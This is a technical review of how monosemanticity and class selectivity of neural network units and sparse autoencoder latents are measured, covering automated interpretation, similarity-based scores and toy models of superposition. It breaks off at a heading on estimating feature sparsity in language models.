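In ResNet18, an image classifier trained on 200 classes, using a penalty to reduce mean CCMAS from 0.35 to 0.22 raised test accuracy from 51.6 to 53.6 per cent. At a mean CCMAS of 0.12, accuracy was about the same as without the penalty, and further reductions in CCMAS lowered accuracy. In ResNet20, trained on CIFAR-10, Leavitt and Morcos cut class selectivity by a factor of 2.5 with no loss of accuracy, and by a factor of about 20 with a loss of about two percentage points.

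Rewarding class selectivity lowered accuracy. In ResNet18, even the weakest reward tested lowered it significantly, and a strong one reduced it to about 25 per cent.

Leavitt and Morcos tested whether the penalty had only moved class selectivity from single units to combinations of units. They searched each layer for the combinations with the highest CCMAS. These also became less selective as the penalty increased, so the selectivity had not just moved.

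They also checked whether the reward had produced units that hardly ever fire, since a unit that responds to only ten cat images has a CCMAS of 1. This was not the main cause. In ResNet18, units that were silent on at least half of the images made up more than 10 per cent of the total only with extreme rewards, well after accuracy had dropped. Class selectivity can therefore change a lot while most units remain active on most inputs. (Averaging each channel over all positions in an image probably helped here, since the average is zero only if the channel is silent everywhere.)

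Based on this, *Towards falsifiable interpretability research* (2020) suggests that class selectivity in single neurons may mislead researchers trying to understand how networks work.

Ranadive, Thakurdesai and colleagues (2023), in *On the special role of class-selective neurons in early training*, tracked class selectivity in ResNet-50 throughout training on ImageNet. Selectivity rose sharply in the first epoch (the first pass through the training data), then fell within a few epochs in all but the last group of layers. Penalising selectivity in the earlier layers from the start of training significantly reduced the network's final accuracy, but starting the same penalty after one to five epochs made little difference.

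Ranadive and colleagues exempted the last group of layers from the penalty. Selectivity stayed high there, and removing the most selective channels did more damage than removing random ones. Their results suggest that early and middle layers need class-selective units only briefly, while the layers closest to the output continue to rely on them. Why the early phase of training matters is still unknown.

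Overall accuracy can also hide effects on particular classes. Kawamura and colleagues silenced 22 neurons that their method had linked to both angry and happy speech. The sound model became worse at recognising these two emotions, while its accuracy on the others changed only slightly. Silencing 22 random neurons had smaller, scattered effects. This evidence is modest, since it comes from one pair of emotions and a similar test on music gave a different result. Silencing 26 neurons linked to both classical music and jazz most clearly improved the model's accuracy on country and pop.

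These experiments all measure selectivity for labelled classes, but a unit may be selective for something else. Like the animal unit earlier, a perfect dog detector scores badly if the labels are individual breeds. If 100 of the 1,000 classes are dog breeds, its CCMAS for any one breed is 0.82, lower than the random unit's 0.98, and its precision is 1 per cent. The monarch units in AlexNet may likewise detect something common in pictures of monarchs, such as a wing pattern, that also appears in other pictures.

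Morcos and colleagues acknowledged that they had measured selectivity only for classes, and that their results might not apply to selectivity for other features. Leavitt and Morcos describe a 2018 study by Jumpei Ukita that measured selectivity for one such feature, the angle of edges and stripes. In that study, removing units that were highly selective for angle did more damage than removing less selective ones. *IRIS* (2026) measures the same kind of selectivity in vision transformers, a newer type of image network, by showing them patterns at different angles. The label here is the pattern's angle, which the researcher controls, rather than an object's name.

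The right labels can also be broader than object classes. Dravid and colleagues studied language-model neurons whose activations closely match those of neurons in independently trained models. They used these neurons to select text from one domain of computer code, almost as accurately as with the true labels. Further training on this text worked as well as training on text selected with the true labels.

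## Scoring whether a unit responds to one concept without class labels

Suitable labels are often unavailable for sparse autoencoders, which may have tens of thousands of latents whose concepts nobody knows in advance. One solution is to have a language model describe what activates a unit, then test that description as if it were a label. Another is to measure how similar the activating inputs are to one another. Both methods can distinguish between equally sparse units, but how often a unit fires still affects its score.

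### Automated interpretation

Steven Bills and colleagues at OpenAI introduced automated interpretation in 2023. It usually has four steps.

1. Collect the passages of text that activate the unit most strongly.
2. Show them to a language model, the explainer, which writes a short description of what they have in common.
3. Give a second model, the judge, the description and some new passages, without the activations. The judge predicts how the unit responds to each passage.
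4. Compare the predictions with the real activations.

In the original version, the judge predicts activations on a scale set by the unit's maximum. In a 2024 version by Gonçalo Paulo and colleagues, it predicts only whether the unit fires. Zhang and Wang (2026), in *Rethinking SAE Evaluation*, explain how both can fail. Suppose a unit fires on 0.01 per cent of tokens, some about Socrates and some about Los Angeles. A random sample of 100 tokens has a 99 per cent chance of containing none of these. The judge can then get every answer right by predicting that the unit never fires, even if the description mentions only Socrates. If a unit fires almost everywhere, the sample contains no inputs on which it doesn't fire, so the judge can be right by always predicting that it does. Predicting the size of the activation doesn't solve this if there are outliers. If one activation is 100 and the rest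 are below 10, a ten-step scale puts all the rest in the lowest step.

A common remedy is to test equal numbers of firing and silent inputs, but this hides how many false alarms a description would produce at the unit's natural firing rate. Suppose a description matches 90 per cent of the inputs on which a unit fires and 5 per cent of those on which it is silent. On a balanced test, a judge using the description to predict firing is right 92.5 per cent of the time, the average of 90 and 95. But if the unit naturally fires on 0.1 per cent of inputs, a million inputs include 1,000 on which it fires and 999,000 on which it is silent. The description matches 900 of the firing inputs and 49,950 of the silent ones, so its precision, the share of its matches that are correct, is about 1.8 per cent.

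| Natural firing frequency | Balanced score | Precision of the description |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 92.5% | 94.7% |
| 10% | 92.5% | 66.7% |
| 1% | 92.5% | 15.4% |
| 0.1% | 92.5% | 1.8% |
| 0.01% | 92.5% | 0.2% |

Low precision here means the description is too broad. "Legal text" would be a poor description of a unit that fires only on one rare clause, but a balanced test would barely penalise the description, because few randomly chosen passages that don't activate the unit are legal.

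For the unit that fires on 0.1 per cent of inputs, a precision of 50 per cent would require a false-alarm rate of about 0.09 per cent. A small test can't establish a rate that low. Even if the true rate were 3 per cent, a test with 100 silent inputs would have a 5 per cent chance of showing no false alarms. Reporting recall, the false-alarm rate and firing frequency separately is therefore better than combining them in one balanced score.

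Using only the strongest examples causes a different error. It makes a unit look easier to describe than it is. The AlexNet unit with 59 monarchs among its 60 strongest images would probably get the description "monarch butterfly", although most of its weaker responses are to other things. In *Beyond Redundancy*, Xu, Tan and colleagues (2025) scored descriptions of latents at different levels of activation. For all four kinds of autoencoder they compared, scores were higher when they counted only stronger activations. Weak activations may be noisy or may reflect other concepts, but leaving them out has the same effect in either case.

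A description can also score well while naming several concepts. For example, "cat faces, car fronts and cat legs" might predict the polysemantic InceptionV1 neuron's activations very well. Zhang and Wang acknowledge that an accurate description doesn't determine how many concepts a unit represents. Someone still has to judge that by reading the description.

### Ranking strong, medium and weak activations

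Zhang and Wang's version of automated interpretation is DAME (Dominance-Aware Monosemanticity Evaluation). For each latent, the explainer receives the 20 sequences with the highest activations and writes a one-sentence description of at most 15 words. The researchers divide other sequences into groups with high, medium and low activation. In each of 20 questions, the judge receives one example from each group and ranks the three by activation, using only the description. The latent's score is the share of questions in which the whole order is correct. Guessing would give about 17 per cent, because three examples have six possible orders.

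This tests more of the activation range than a yes-or-no prediction. Zhang and Wang compared the methods on 80 synthetic features, each with one correct description and one that swapped the feature's high and medium activations. DAME scored the correct description higher for all 80. Predicting activations on a scale did so for 67, and yes-or-no methods did so for at most 22.

DAME leaves out rare latents because it requires at least 80 sequences in which the latent fires. That is 5 per cent of the sequences in the paper's typical setting of 50 batches of 32. DAME also draws equally from the three groups, so like other balanced tests, it doesn't show how often a description would match inputs in ordinary text where the latent doesn't fire.

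### The MonoSemanticity score

The MonoSemanticity score replaces the description with a measure of similarity. *Sparse Autoencoders Learn Monosemantic Features in Vision-Language Models* (Pach, Karthik and colleagues, 2025) introduced it for images. It requires no labels, but it requires an image encoder, a separate network that turns each image into a list of numbers called an embedding. Images with similar content should have similar embeddings.

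1. Record the unit's activation on each image, and rescale the activations so that the lowest is 0 and the highest is 1. Call the result for image n aₙ.
2. Compute the embedding of every image and the cosine similarity sₙₘ for every pair. This is 1 if two embeddings point in the same direction and 0 if they are at right angles.
3. Weight each pair by the product of its two activations, aₙaₘ.
4. Take the weighted average over all pairs of different images:

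MS = Σ aₙaₘsₙₘ / Σ aₙaₘ

In the example from this report's first table, suppose the encoder gives the two dog photographs a similarity of 0.8, any other pair of animals 0.4, and a dog and a tax form 0.1. The dog unit then scores 0.8 and the mixed unit 0.1, although they have the same lifetime sparseness. The animal unit is active on four images, which form six pairs, so it scores (0.8 + 5 × 0.4)/6, or 0.47. It responds to one concept but scores much lower than the dog unit because animals look less alike than dogs do.

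Pach and colleagues compared the score with human judgement on 1,000 pairs of units. For each pair, three people saw the 16 images that most activated each unit and chose the set that looked "more similar and focused on the same thing". The majority chose the higher-scoring unit's set in 82.8 per cent of cases, where chance would give 50 per cent. Agreement was only 56.6 per cent when the scores differed by less than 0.1, but reached 100 per cent when they differed by 0.8 to 0.9. The score therefore detects large differences well. Since people saw only the images that activated each unit most strongly, the study can't show that the score detects weaker responses to other concepts.

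The scores depend heavily on the encoder. The preprint of the same paper, *Sparse Autoencoders Learn Monosemantic Features in Vision-Language Models* (2025), reports that neurons in one layer of CLIP, a network trained on images and their captions, scored about 0.01 on average when the encoder was DINOv2 and 0.48 when it was a smaller version of CLIP. Scores from the two encoders matched human judgments about equally often, so the encoders were similarly good at ranking units. But a score of 0.5 has no fixed meaning, and scores can only be compared if they come from the same encoder and images.

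### How firing frequency affects the MonoSemanticity score

The weighted average is very sensitive to low activations on many images. Suppose a unit has activation 1 on ten koala photographs and 0 on 990 other images. If each pair of koala photographs has a similarity of 0.9, the unit scores 0.9. Now suppose the activation is 0.05 on all but one of the other images. Each pair of weakly activating images has a tiny weight, but there are almost half a million such pairs, so the koala pairs have less than 3 per cent of the total weight. If all other pairs have a similarity of 0.01, the score drops to about 0.03, even though the unit still responds to koalas 20 times as strongly as to anything else.

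This problem probably affects the neurons of the original network. Their activations can be negative, so rescaling moves an ordinary activation near zero to somewhere in the middle of the range, and almost every image gets substantial weight. The score then approaches the average similarity of all image pairs, regardless of which images activate the neuron most. This would explain why the neurons in a layer had almost identical scores, with an average of 0.0135 and a standard deviation of 0.0003. We therefore can't conclude from the low scores that every neuron is highly polysemantic. The problem doesn't affect autoencoder latents whose activation is exactly zero on most images.

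Units that fire very rarely have unreliable scores for a different reason. If a latent fires on only two images, its score is the similarity of that pair, so two nearly identical photographs would give it a score near 1. If it fires on only one image, the score is undefined. In the widest autoencoders that Pach and colleagues tested, the best latent in every CLIP layer scored 1.00. We can't tell whether these latents detect a concept or only a few duplicates without knowing how many images activated them.

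Anyone computing the score should use the published paper's formula, given above. The preprint divides by the number of pairs instead of the total weight, which would give a unit that fires equally on 0.1 per cent of images about a millionth of its proper score. This is probably a misprint, since the preprint reports scores of up to 1.00.

### The Tversky score

*Measuring Monosemanticity in Sparse Autoencoders via Latent Activation Coherence* proposes a score that needs no labels or external encoder. The score compares inputs based on which of the autoencoder's latents they activate, using psychologist Amos Tversky's theory of similarity.

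1. Mark each latent as on for an input if its activation is above its mean on the training data, and off otherwise.
2. Collect the inputs for which the latent of interest is on.
3. For each pair of these inputs, divide the number of latents that are on for both by the number that are on for at least one.
4. Average the results over up to 1,000 random pairs.

Tversky's general formula has an adjustable weight for latents that are on for only one of the two inputs. The paper sets this weight to 1, which gives the ratio in step 3, known as the Jaccard index.

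We can calculate this score for the three units in the first table by treating them as a small autoencoder. The first dog photograph activates all three units, and the second activates the dog and animal units. The two photographs share two of three units, so the dog unit scores 0.67. The first dog photograph and the tax form both activate the mixed unit, which is the only one of the three they share, so it scores 0.33. The animal unit scores 0.56, the average over its six pairs.

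A latent's score depends on which other latents exist. If we remove the animal unit, the dog unit and the mixed unit both score 0.5, although their own activations haven't changed. The score also stays the same if we swap the labels on whole columns of the response table. It measures whether a latent's inputs activate similar sets of latents. This often reflects shared content but doesn't guarantee it, so the score is not a content score in the sense used here.

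Sparsity affects the score directly, because any two inputs that activate a latent share at least that latent. If two inputs each activate ten latents and share only one, the ratio is 1/19, or about 0.05. With 64 latents each, it is 1/127, or about 0.008. If every input activates a single latent, each latent with at least two inputs scores 1, regardless of what the inputs show. A higher Tversky score in a sparser autoencoder is therefore weak evidence that its latents are more monosemantic.

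The threshold also varies with how often a latent fires. If a latent has activation 1 on 1 per cent of inputs and 0 elsewhere, its threshold is 0.01, so even a very weak response to something else would count. If it has activation 1 on half of the inputs and 0 elsewhere, its threshold is 0.5, which would exclude most weak responses.

The researchers compared their score with the MonoSemanticity score, latent by latent, in 54 autoencoders. The rank correlations ranged from 0.22 to 0.93. They trained the autoencoders on activations from three networks and also used each network as the encoder for the MonoSemanticity score. The table shows part of this range for each network. K is the number of latents allowed to be active, either on each input or on average.

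| Network | Average similarity of two embeddings | Correlations with K = 10 | Correlations with K = 64 |
|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv3 | 0.07 | 0.50 to 0.88 | 0.77 to 0.89 |
| BLIP2 | 0.33 | 0.62 to 0.81 | 0.75 to 0.82 |
| CLIP | 0.52 | 0.22 to 0.54 | 0.78 to 0.90 |

The researchers attribute much of the disagreement to the encoders. CLIP's embeddings point in similar directions even for unrelated images, which raises the MonoSemanticity score. But this can't fully explain CLIP's low correlations, because the correlations were high with the same encoder when K was 64. Sparsity therefore affects the two scores and how well they agree.

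The paper tests whether autoencoders with higher average Tversky scores have latents that matter more for recognising a class. It doesn't compare the score with human judgement. The researchers trained a simple classifier on each autoencoder's latents, removed the latent most important for a class, and measured the drop in accuracy on that class. Across autoencoders, the drop correlated with the average Tversky score at 0.84 for DINOv3, 0.78 for CLIP and 0.72 for BLIP2. The MonoSemanticity score had similar correlations of 0.88, 0.72 and 0.82. But the autoencoders differed in K, and removing one latent tended to reduce accuracy more when K was small, so some of the correlation may come from sparsity rather than meaning.

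### The Feature Monosemanticity Score

The Feature Monosemanticity Score (FMS) tests whether a concept is concentrated in one latent. Unlike the scores above, it requires labels, but these can be for any concept, not just the classes of a standard dataset. In *Measuring and Guiding Monosemanticity*, Härle, Friedrich and colleagues (2025) used labels for toxicity, Shakespearean style and 24 kinds of personal information, such as telephone numbers.

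The score uses decision trees, which sort inputs through a series of yes-or-no questions, such as whether a certain latent's activation is above 0.3.

1. Train a tree to separate inputs with the concept from inputs without it. The question at the top of the tree uses the most informative latent. Call the accuracy of that question alone A₀.
2. Remove this latent, train a new tree, and call the accuracy of its top question A₁. The local score is 2(A₀ − A₁), which is high if no other latent can do the same job.
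3. Return to the original tree and measure how much accuracy improves as it uses more latents. The global score is 1 minus the average improvement over A₀.
4. Multiply A₀ by the average of the local and global scores.

In one example from Härle and colleagues, A₀ was 0.75, the local score 0.10 and the global score 0.79. The formula gives 0.75 × (0.10 + 0.79)/2, or about 0.33. (They report 0.34, presumably from unrounded values.)

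Their standard autoencoder averaged 0.27 over the three datasets, close to the 0.25 that the formula gives for a concept the autoencoder doesn't represent at all. In that case every latent has an accuracy of 0.5, the local score is 0, and the global score is 1 because adding latents doesn't help. Low scores are therefore hard to interpret without A₀, which averaged 0.70 for this autoencoder and showed that its latents did carry some information.

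To check that the score responds to concentration, Härle and colleagues trained another autoencoder, using the labels to assign each concept to a chosen latent. This supervised autoencoder scored 0.52 on average. The standard autoencoder needed an average of 41 latents to match the accuracy of the supervised one's best single latent. The check uses labels for the same concepts in both training and scoring, so it doesn't show whether people would consider the latents monosemantic.

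The main weakness of FMS is that it mostly measures whether one latent is enough to detect a concept, not whether the latent responds to only one concept. Suppose a latent fires on all dog photographs and all tax forms. If the test compares only dogs with cats, and no other latent helps tell them apart, the latent gets a perfect score of 1. If an autoencoder has two identical latents that each detect dogs perfectly, the score is only 0.5, because removing one has no effect.

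A hierarchy of concepts can also lower the score. In the first table, the dog unit separates dogs from everything else perfectly. After we remove it, the animal unit still separates them with 83 per cent accuracy if dogs and other inputs have equal weight. The FMS for "dog" is therefore 0.67, although having one unit for dogs and another for animals seems reasonable.

The score also assumes that the concept is present in half of the inputs. If it were present in 1 per cent, a tree could reach 99 per cent accuracy by always predicting "absent", and the local score could never exceed 0.02. Balancing the inputs avoids this but hides false alarms, as it does in automated interpretation. On balanced inputs, the score also penalises rare, specific latents. A latent that fires on a tenth of toxic passages and never on anything else has an accuracy of only 55 per cent.

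### The Atomic Interpretable Unit framework

Zhang and Wang argue that researchers should evaluate the whole set of latents as well as each latent separately. They treat latents as atomic interpretable units, meaning that an explanation of a network's behaviour refers to them without breaking them down further. A good set should meet five criteria.

| Criterion | Meaning | How Zhang and Wang measure it |
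|---|---|---|
| Non-redundancy | No two latents stand for the same concept | Similarity of the latents' directions in the decoder |
| Completeness | Every concept has a latent | Error in reconstructing the original activations |
| Monosemanticity | Each latent stands for one concept | DAME |
| No dead units | Every latent is in use | Firing frequency |
| Per-input sparsity | Few latents are active on each input | L0 |

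Monosemanticity and sparsity are separate criteria here. Zhang and Wang want few active latents because people can't follow an explanation with a thousand parts, even if every part has a clear meaning.

They evaluated more than 600 autoencoders and found that the average score across latents can be too favourable. They ranked latents by dominance, which is a latent's share of the total activation on an input, averaged over inputs. The most dominant quarter averaged a DAME score of 61.8 per cent, compared with 64.1 per cent for the rest. The difference is small, and about a third of the autoencoders didn't show it. But it remained among latents with similar firing frequencies, so frequency alone doesn't explain it. They also trained 210 autoencoders on synthetic data with known concepts, which removed the need for a language model as judge. Again, the firings of the most dominant latents were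 less likely to stay within a single concept.

Zhang and Wang call this hidden polysemanticity, because an average over all latents gives a rarely used latent the same weight as one that contributes to almost every explanation. A researcher who uses the latents to explain a network's behaviour will encounter the dominant ones most often.

The dominant latents were also more redundant. Zhang and Wang count two latents as redundant if the cosine similarity of their decoder directions is at least 0.7. In the median autoencoder, the most dominant quarter had 1.64 times as many redundant connections per latent as the average. To check whether similar directions mean similar concepts, they compared the descriptions of 95,206 pairs of latents. Latents with more similar directions tended to have more similar descriptions, but the correlation was only 0.42, so some pairs that count as redundant may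 represent different concepts.

Scoring latents separately can miss redundancy, as one pair from a small language model shows. The first fires on "the" and the second on possessives such as "whose". They fired 316 and 57 times respectively, but only 7 times together. Each has a clear description, yet their decoder directions have a similarity of 0.74. When the researchers added either direction to the network's activations at places where neither latent was active, both usually made the same word more likely to come next. A description of when each latent fires would miss this similarity in their effects on the network.

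### Whether "animals" is one concept

The scores give different results for broad concepts. The table below shows three of the scores for the small example. The description scores come from a balanced test of the best description that names one concept, and the MonoSemanticity scores use the similarities assumed earlier.

| Unit | Best single-concept description | Description score | MonoSemanticity score | Tversky score |
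|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dog unit | "Dogs" | 1.00 | 0.80 | 0.67 |
| Animal unit | "Animals" | 1.00 | 0.47 | 0.56 |
| Mixed unit | "Tax forms" | 0.75 | 0.10 | 0.33 |

All three scores rank the mixed unit last, but only the description score treats "animals" and "dogs" as equally good concepts. If the explainer may name two concepts, the description "dogs or tax forms" raises the mixed unit's description score to 0.92. Automated interpretation is therefore fairer to broad concepts, but it needs a rule for which descriptions count as one concept.

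Pach and colleagues' preprint includes a larger example, using photographs of plants and animals. The autoencoder had five nested groups of latents, and training pushed the earlier groups to represent broader categories. The average MonoSemanticity score rose from 0.06 in the first group to 0.24 in the last. The first group's low score could mean that its latents mix unrelated species or that they detect broad categories whose members look different, and the score can't distinguish between the two.

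Human judgement doesn't remove the ambiguity either. Participants in Pach and colleagues' study chose the set of images that looked more similar and focused. Most would presumably choose 16 images of koalas over images of 16 different animals, even if the unit behind each set detects exactly one concept.

Zhang and Wang define monosemanticity relative to a set of concepts at a stated level of detail. *Getting Monosemantic About Monosemanticity* (2026) builds this into a definition with two conditions. The unit must correspond to a single variable that plays a causal role in the network's computation, and splitting it further must not improve the explanation at the chosen level of detail. For example, a unit that responds to animals is monosemantic if the network uses "animal" as one variable and we want to explain how the network separates animals from objects. It may not be monosemantic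 if we want to explain how the network tells dogs from horses.

None of the scores in the table measures a unit's causal role, so by this definition they are only indirect evidence. Changing a latent's activation and observing the output is more direct, but the output may suggest a broader or narrower concept than the images that activate the latent. Pach and colleagues found that increasing the activation of a latent for golden retrievers could make an image-describing model mention dogs in general. They suggest that the part of the model that writes text may not distinguish breeds well. The same latent could therefore represent a breed in the image network and dogs in general in the model's text.

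## How the rarity of features affects which neurons mix concepts

A content score can show that a unit responds to several concepts, but not why. One cause is feature sparsity, the rarity of features in the data. If two features rarely occur together, a network can use the same dimension for both with little interference. Rare features can therefore produce polysemantic neurons, which may also be rarely active.

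### Two features in one dimension

Suppose the data contain two equally important features, x₁ and x₂. Each is present with probability p, independently of the other. A feature's value is drawn uniformly between 0 and 1 when it is present and is 0 otherwise. The network has to pass both values through one hidden dimension and then reconstruct them. Its loss is the sum of their squared errors.

One solution is for the two features to share the dimension. The hidden value is h = x₁ − x₂, and the network reconstructs x₁ as ReLU(h) and x₂ as ReLU(−h), where ReLU keeps positive numbers and turns negative ones into 0.

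Both reconstructions are exact unless both features are present. For example, if x₁ is 0.7 and x₂ is 0.2, then h is 0.5, and the network reconstructs the values as 0.5 and 0. Both are off by 0.2, the smaller of the two inputs. The square of the smaller of two uniform values averages 1/6, so the sum of the two squared errors averages 1/3 when both features are present. This happens with probability p², so the expected loss is p²/3.

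The other solution is to keep x₁ and drop x₂. The network reconstructs x₁ exactly and always predicts the mean of x₂, which is p/2. The expected loss is the variance of x₂, which is p/3 − p²/4.

Sharing is cheaper when p²/3 is less than p/3 − p²/4, which is true when p is below 4/7.

| p | Loss from sharing | Loss from dropping one feature | Inputs on which the shared h is nonzero |
|---|---|---|---|
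| 0.01 | 0.00003 | 0.0033 | 2% |
| 0.1 | 0.0033 | 0.031 | 19% |
| 0.5 | 0.083 | 0.104 | 75% |
| 0.8 | 0.213 | 0.107 | 96% |

When each feature is present with a small probability p, the loss from dropping one is roughly proportional to p, but the loss from making two features share a dimension is proportional to p². At p = 0.01, dropping a feature adds about 100 times as much loss as sharing. The shared dimension is then nonzero on only 2 per cent of inputs, the same as a dimension dedicated to a single feature present in 2 per cent of inputs.

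Sharing works only because of the ReLU. Without it, the network would reconstruct x₂ as −x₁ whenever x₁ appeared alone, so it would produce an error whenever either feature was present.

The threshold of 4/7 is specific to this example. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) works through a version in which a feature's value is always 1 when it is present. Sharing then adds 2p² to the loss, and dropping a feature adds p if the network predicts 0 for it, so the threshold is 1/2. If the network predicts the mean instead, the threshold falls to 1/3.

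Whether features share a neuron also depends on their relative importance. In the original example with p = 0.1, sharing gives a lower loss than dropping x₂ as long as errors on x₂ count for at least 6 per cent as much as errors on x₁. With p = 0.5, this threshold rises to 67 per cent.

### Toy networks with too few neurons

Elhage and colleagues trained small networks on the same task, but with five features and two dimensions. When every feature was always present, a network kept the two most important and dropped the rest. When each feature was absent 80 per cent of the time, the network represented four features as two opposite pairs, like x₁ and x₂ above. At 90 per cent, it represented all five as directions forming a pentagon.

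The hidden layer in these networks has no activation function, so rotating it doesn't change the output and its individual neurons have no special role. To study neurons, Elhage and colleagues added a ReLU to the hidden layer. They gave the network five neurons and ten features of decreasing importance. For each setting they displayed, they trained 1,000 networks and examined the one with the lowest loss.

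| Frequency of each feature | Neurons with one feature | Neurons with several | Features represented |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 or more | 5 | 0 | 5 |
| 0.2 to 0.5 | 3 | 2 | 6 |
| 0.15 | 2 | 3 | 7 |
| 0.12 | 1 | 4 | 7 |
| 0.05 to 0.08 | 0 | 5 | 8 |
| 0.04 or less | 0 | 5 | 10 |

In the last row, each feature corresponds to a pair of neurons. Five neurons form ten pairs, so if every feature has its own pair, each neuron responds to four features. With a feature frequency of 0.04, each neuron would be active on about 15 per cent of inputs, while the monosemantic neurons in the first row are active on at least half. Comparing these networks, we would conclude that sparser neurons are more polysemantic.

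Within a single network, monosemantic neurons can instead be the sparser ones. If all features are equally common, a neuron that responds to four of them is active more often than a neuron that responds to one. The correlation between sparseness and monosemanticity can therefore change sign depending on whether the neurons come from one network or from several networks trained on different data.

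Scherlis, Sachan and colleagues (2022), in *Polysemanticity and Capacity in Neural Networks*, explain sharing in terms of capacity, the fraction of a dimension that a feature gets. If wᵢ is the direction of feature i, its capacity is

Cᵢ = (wᵢ · wᵢ)² / Σⱼ (wᵢ · wⱼ)²

A feature at right angles to all others has a capacity of 1, and each feature in an opposite pair has a capacity of 1/2. The capacities can't add up to more than the number of dimensions.

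If each increase in a feature's capacity reduces the loss less than the one before, it can be best to divide a dimension among several features, but if returns increase, every feature should get a full dimension or nothing.

Scherlis and colleagues solved this exactly for a network that computes a weighted sum of squared features. Returns diminish only if the features' values have positive excess kurtosis. This is the kurtosis of a feature in the data, not of a neuron's activations. Suppose a feature is +1 or −1 with probability p/2 each, and 0 otherwise. Its excess kurtosis is 1/p − 3, which is positive when p is below 1/3. Features share dimensions if their importance falls within a certain range, which is twofold at p = 0.2 and about fiftyfold at p = 0.01. Features above the range get a full dimension, and those below it get none.

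### Why common features can also cause mixing

These results suggest that rarer features lead to more mixing, but Jermyn, Schiefer and Hubinger (2022) found nearly the opposite over much of the range they tested in *Engineering Monosemanticity in Toy Models*.

The researchers generated 512 features and compressed them into 64 dimensions with a fixed random projection. The network received these 64 numbers and had to recover the 512 features, usually with 1,024 neurons. To measure monosemanticity, they presented each feature alone and divided a neuron's largest activation by the sum of its activations over all features. They generally called a neuron monosemantic if the result was above 0.999.

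The share of monosemantic neurons peaked at a feature frequency of about 0.03, when an average input contained 16 features. The share fell steadily as features became more common, and almost no monosemantic neurons were left at a frequency of about 0.25, or 128 features per input.

The difference from Elhage and colleagues' result probably comes from the task. Their network had to fit ten features into five neurons, and combining features caused little error when they were rare. In Jermyn and colleagues' network, the features were already mixed in the input, and there were enough neurons to separate them. Rarity makes separation easier because a long list of numbers can be recovered from a shorter one if most of the long list's entries are zero. Exact recovery is no longer possible once an average input contains about as many features as there are input dimensions. Making features rarer can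 therefore increase mixing in a narrow layer and reduce it in a wide one.

Monosemanticity also fell when features were very rare, but this was a side effect of the training method. Each neuron adds a constant, its bias, to its input before the ReLU. Jermyn and colleagues started the biases at around −1, so that no neuron was active at first. Weight decay then gradually shrank the biases towards 0, and the neurons began to respond and learn. The network learned very rare features slowly, so most of the negative bias had disappeared before it learned them. Slower weight decay produced more monosemantic neurons, and the researchers expect even slower decay and longer training to remove the drop.

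A negative bias probably helps because features overlap in the input. A neuron tuned to one feature also receives weak signals from others, and the bias keeps those signals from activating it.

Even with the same data and architecture, the starting bias strongly affected how monosemantic the networks became. When biases started near 0, the result depended on the learning rate. At the highest rate, 503 of the 512 features each had exactly one monosemantic neuron. At low rates, many neurons were polysemantic, but the loss was the same. With a negative starting bias, networks became highly monosemantic at every learning rate tested. On a harder task that required absolute values, networks with a negative starting bias also needed a higher learning rate or slower weight decay to become monosemantic.

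Even the most monosemantic networks still had about as many polysemantic neurons as input dimensions (65 with 64 dimensions and 33 with 32). These neurons had positive biases and responded to most features, so a check for frequently active units would probably find them.

The effect of the starting bias on loss also depends on the number of neurons. With more neurons than features, networks that started with a negative bias had a lower loss than the more polysemantic networks that started with a bias near 0. With 256 to 512 neurons, the networks with a negative starting bias had a slightly higher loss, and with 16 to 128 there was no visible difference.

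### Other effects of architecture and loss

A mixture-of-experts network divides a layer into several smaller networks, called experts, and sends each input to only some of them. Chaudhari, Nuer and Thorstenson (2025), in *Sparsity and Superposition in Mixture of Experts*, compared such networks with an ordinary network that had the same total number of parameters. The ordinary network represented the most features per dimension, and the number fell as the experts became smaller and more numerous. The sharp switches that Elhage and colleagues had found between dropping a feature and sharing a dimension also disappeared.

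Chaudhari and colleagues call their networks with more experts "more monosemantic", by which they mean that the networks have less superposition. They didn't test whether individual neurons correspond to individual features. Two features can activate the same neurons without superposition if their directions are at right angles. For example, if the directions are (1, 1) and (1, −1), both neurons respond to both features.

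The loss function also affects how many features share a neuron. Shi and colleagues describe a 2026 experiment by Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim in which 50 neurons had to apply a ReLU to each of 100 features. With squared error, the network handled half of the features and dropped the rest. The experiment kept the data and number of neurons the same but raised errors to the fourth power, which penalises large errors more heavily. The network then spread the errors almost evenly over all the features, and each neuron was used for 10 to 12 of them.

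### Mixing by chance

Lecomte and colleagues show in *What Causes Polysemanticity?* that neurons can become polysemantic even when there are enough neurons for every feature. They call this incidental polysemanticity. A network's weights are random before training, so one neuron may happen to respond most strongly to two unrelated features, and training can then strengthen both responses.

This kind of mixing should be less common in wider networks. In a network with m neurons, any two features have a 1/m chance of starting out with the same strongest neuron, so the expected number of such pairs among n features is n(n − 1)/(2m). With 256 features, that is about 128 pairs for 256 neurons and about 8 for 4,096 neurons. Some of these pairs may separate during training.

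How rarely two features occur together also affects whether they share a neuron. Sharing may not increase the loss if the features never occur together, so training creates no pressure to separate them. Features that often occur together should end up in different neurons, because sharing one would cause errors that training reduces.

Lecomte and colleagues identify regularisation, including penalties that encourage sparse activations, as one cause of incidental polysemanticity. Such a penalty favours using a single neuron for each feature, but doesn't prevent two features from sharing one. By contrast, Jermyn and colleagues found that a penalty on activations could produce about as many monosemantic neurons as a negative starting bias. The effect of encouraging sparse activations therefore depends on the network and on how training starts.

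### Features that occur together

Unlike the features discussed so far, real ones often aren't independent. For example, "December" and "Christmas" tend to appear in the same text. Elhage and colleagues found that their networks placed correlated features at right angles if there was room. With less room, the features had similar directions, and with even less, they merged into one. Features that never occurred together tended to have opposite directions.

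Prieto, Stevinson and colleagues (2026) tested this with real text in *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry*. They recorded which of 10,000 common words appeared in each passage of Wikipedia and trained networks to compress and reconstruct these lists. Overlap between related words could help reconstruction, because a passage that contains "December" is more likely to contain "Christmas". Related words formed clusters when the hidden layer had only 200 dimensions. The clusters were weaker with 800 dimensions but returned when the researchers added weight decay.

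Weight decay favours such clusters because they need smaller weights. If every word has its own direction of length 1, the sum of the squared weights is about 10,000. A solution based on correlations only needs a sum equal to the number of dimensions.

Features can therefore share dimensions either because they rarely occur together or because they often do. A neuron that responds to both "December" and "Christmas" may not be polysemantic, since the two are related. Sparse autoencoders can also mix features that often occur together. *The Rate-Distortion-Polysemanticity Tradeoff in SAEs* (2026) attributes polysemantic latents in these autoencoders to a high probability that two features are present at once, even if the features are not correlated.

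### Estimating feature sparsity in language models

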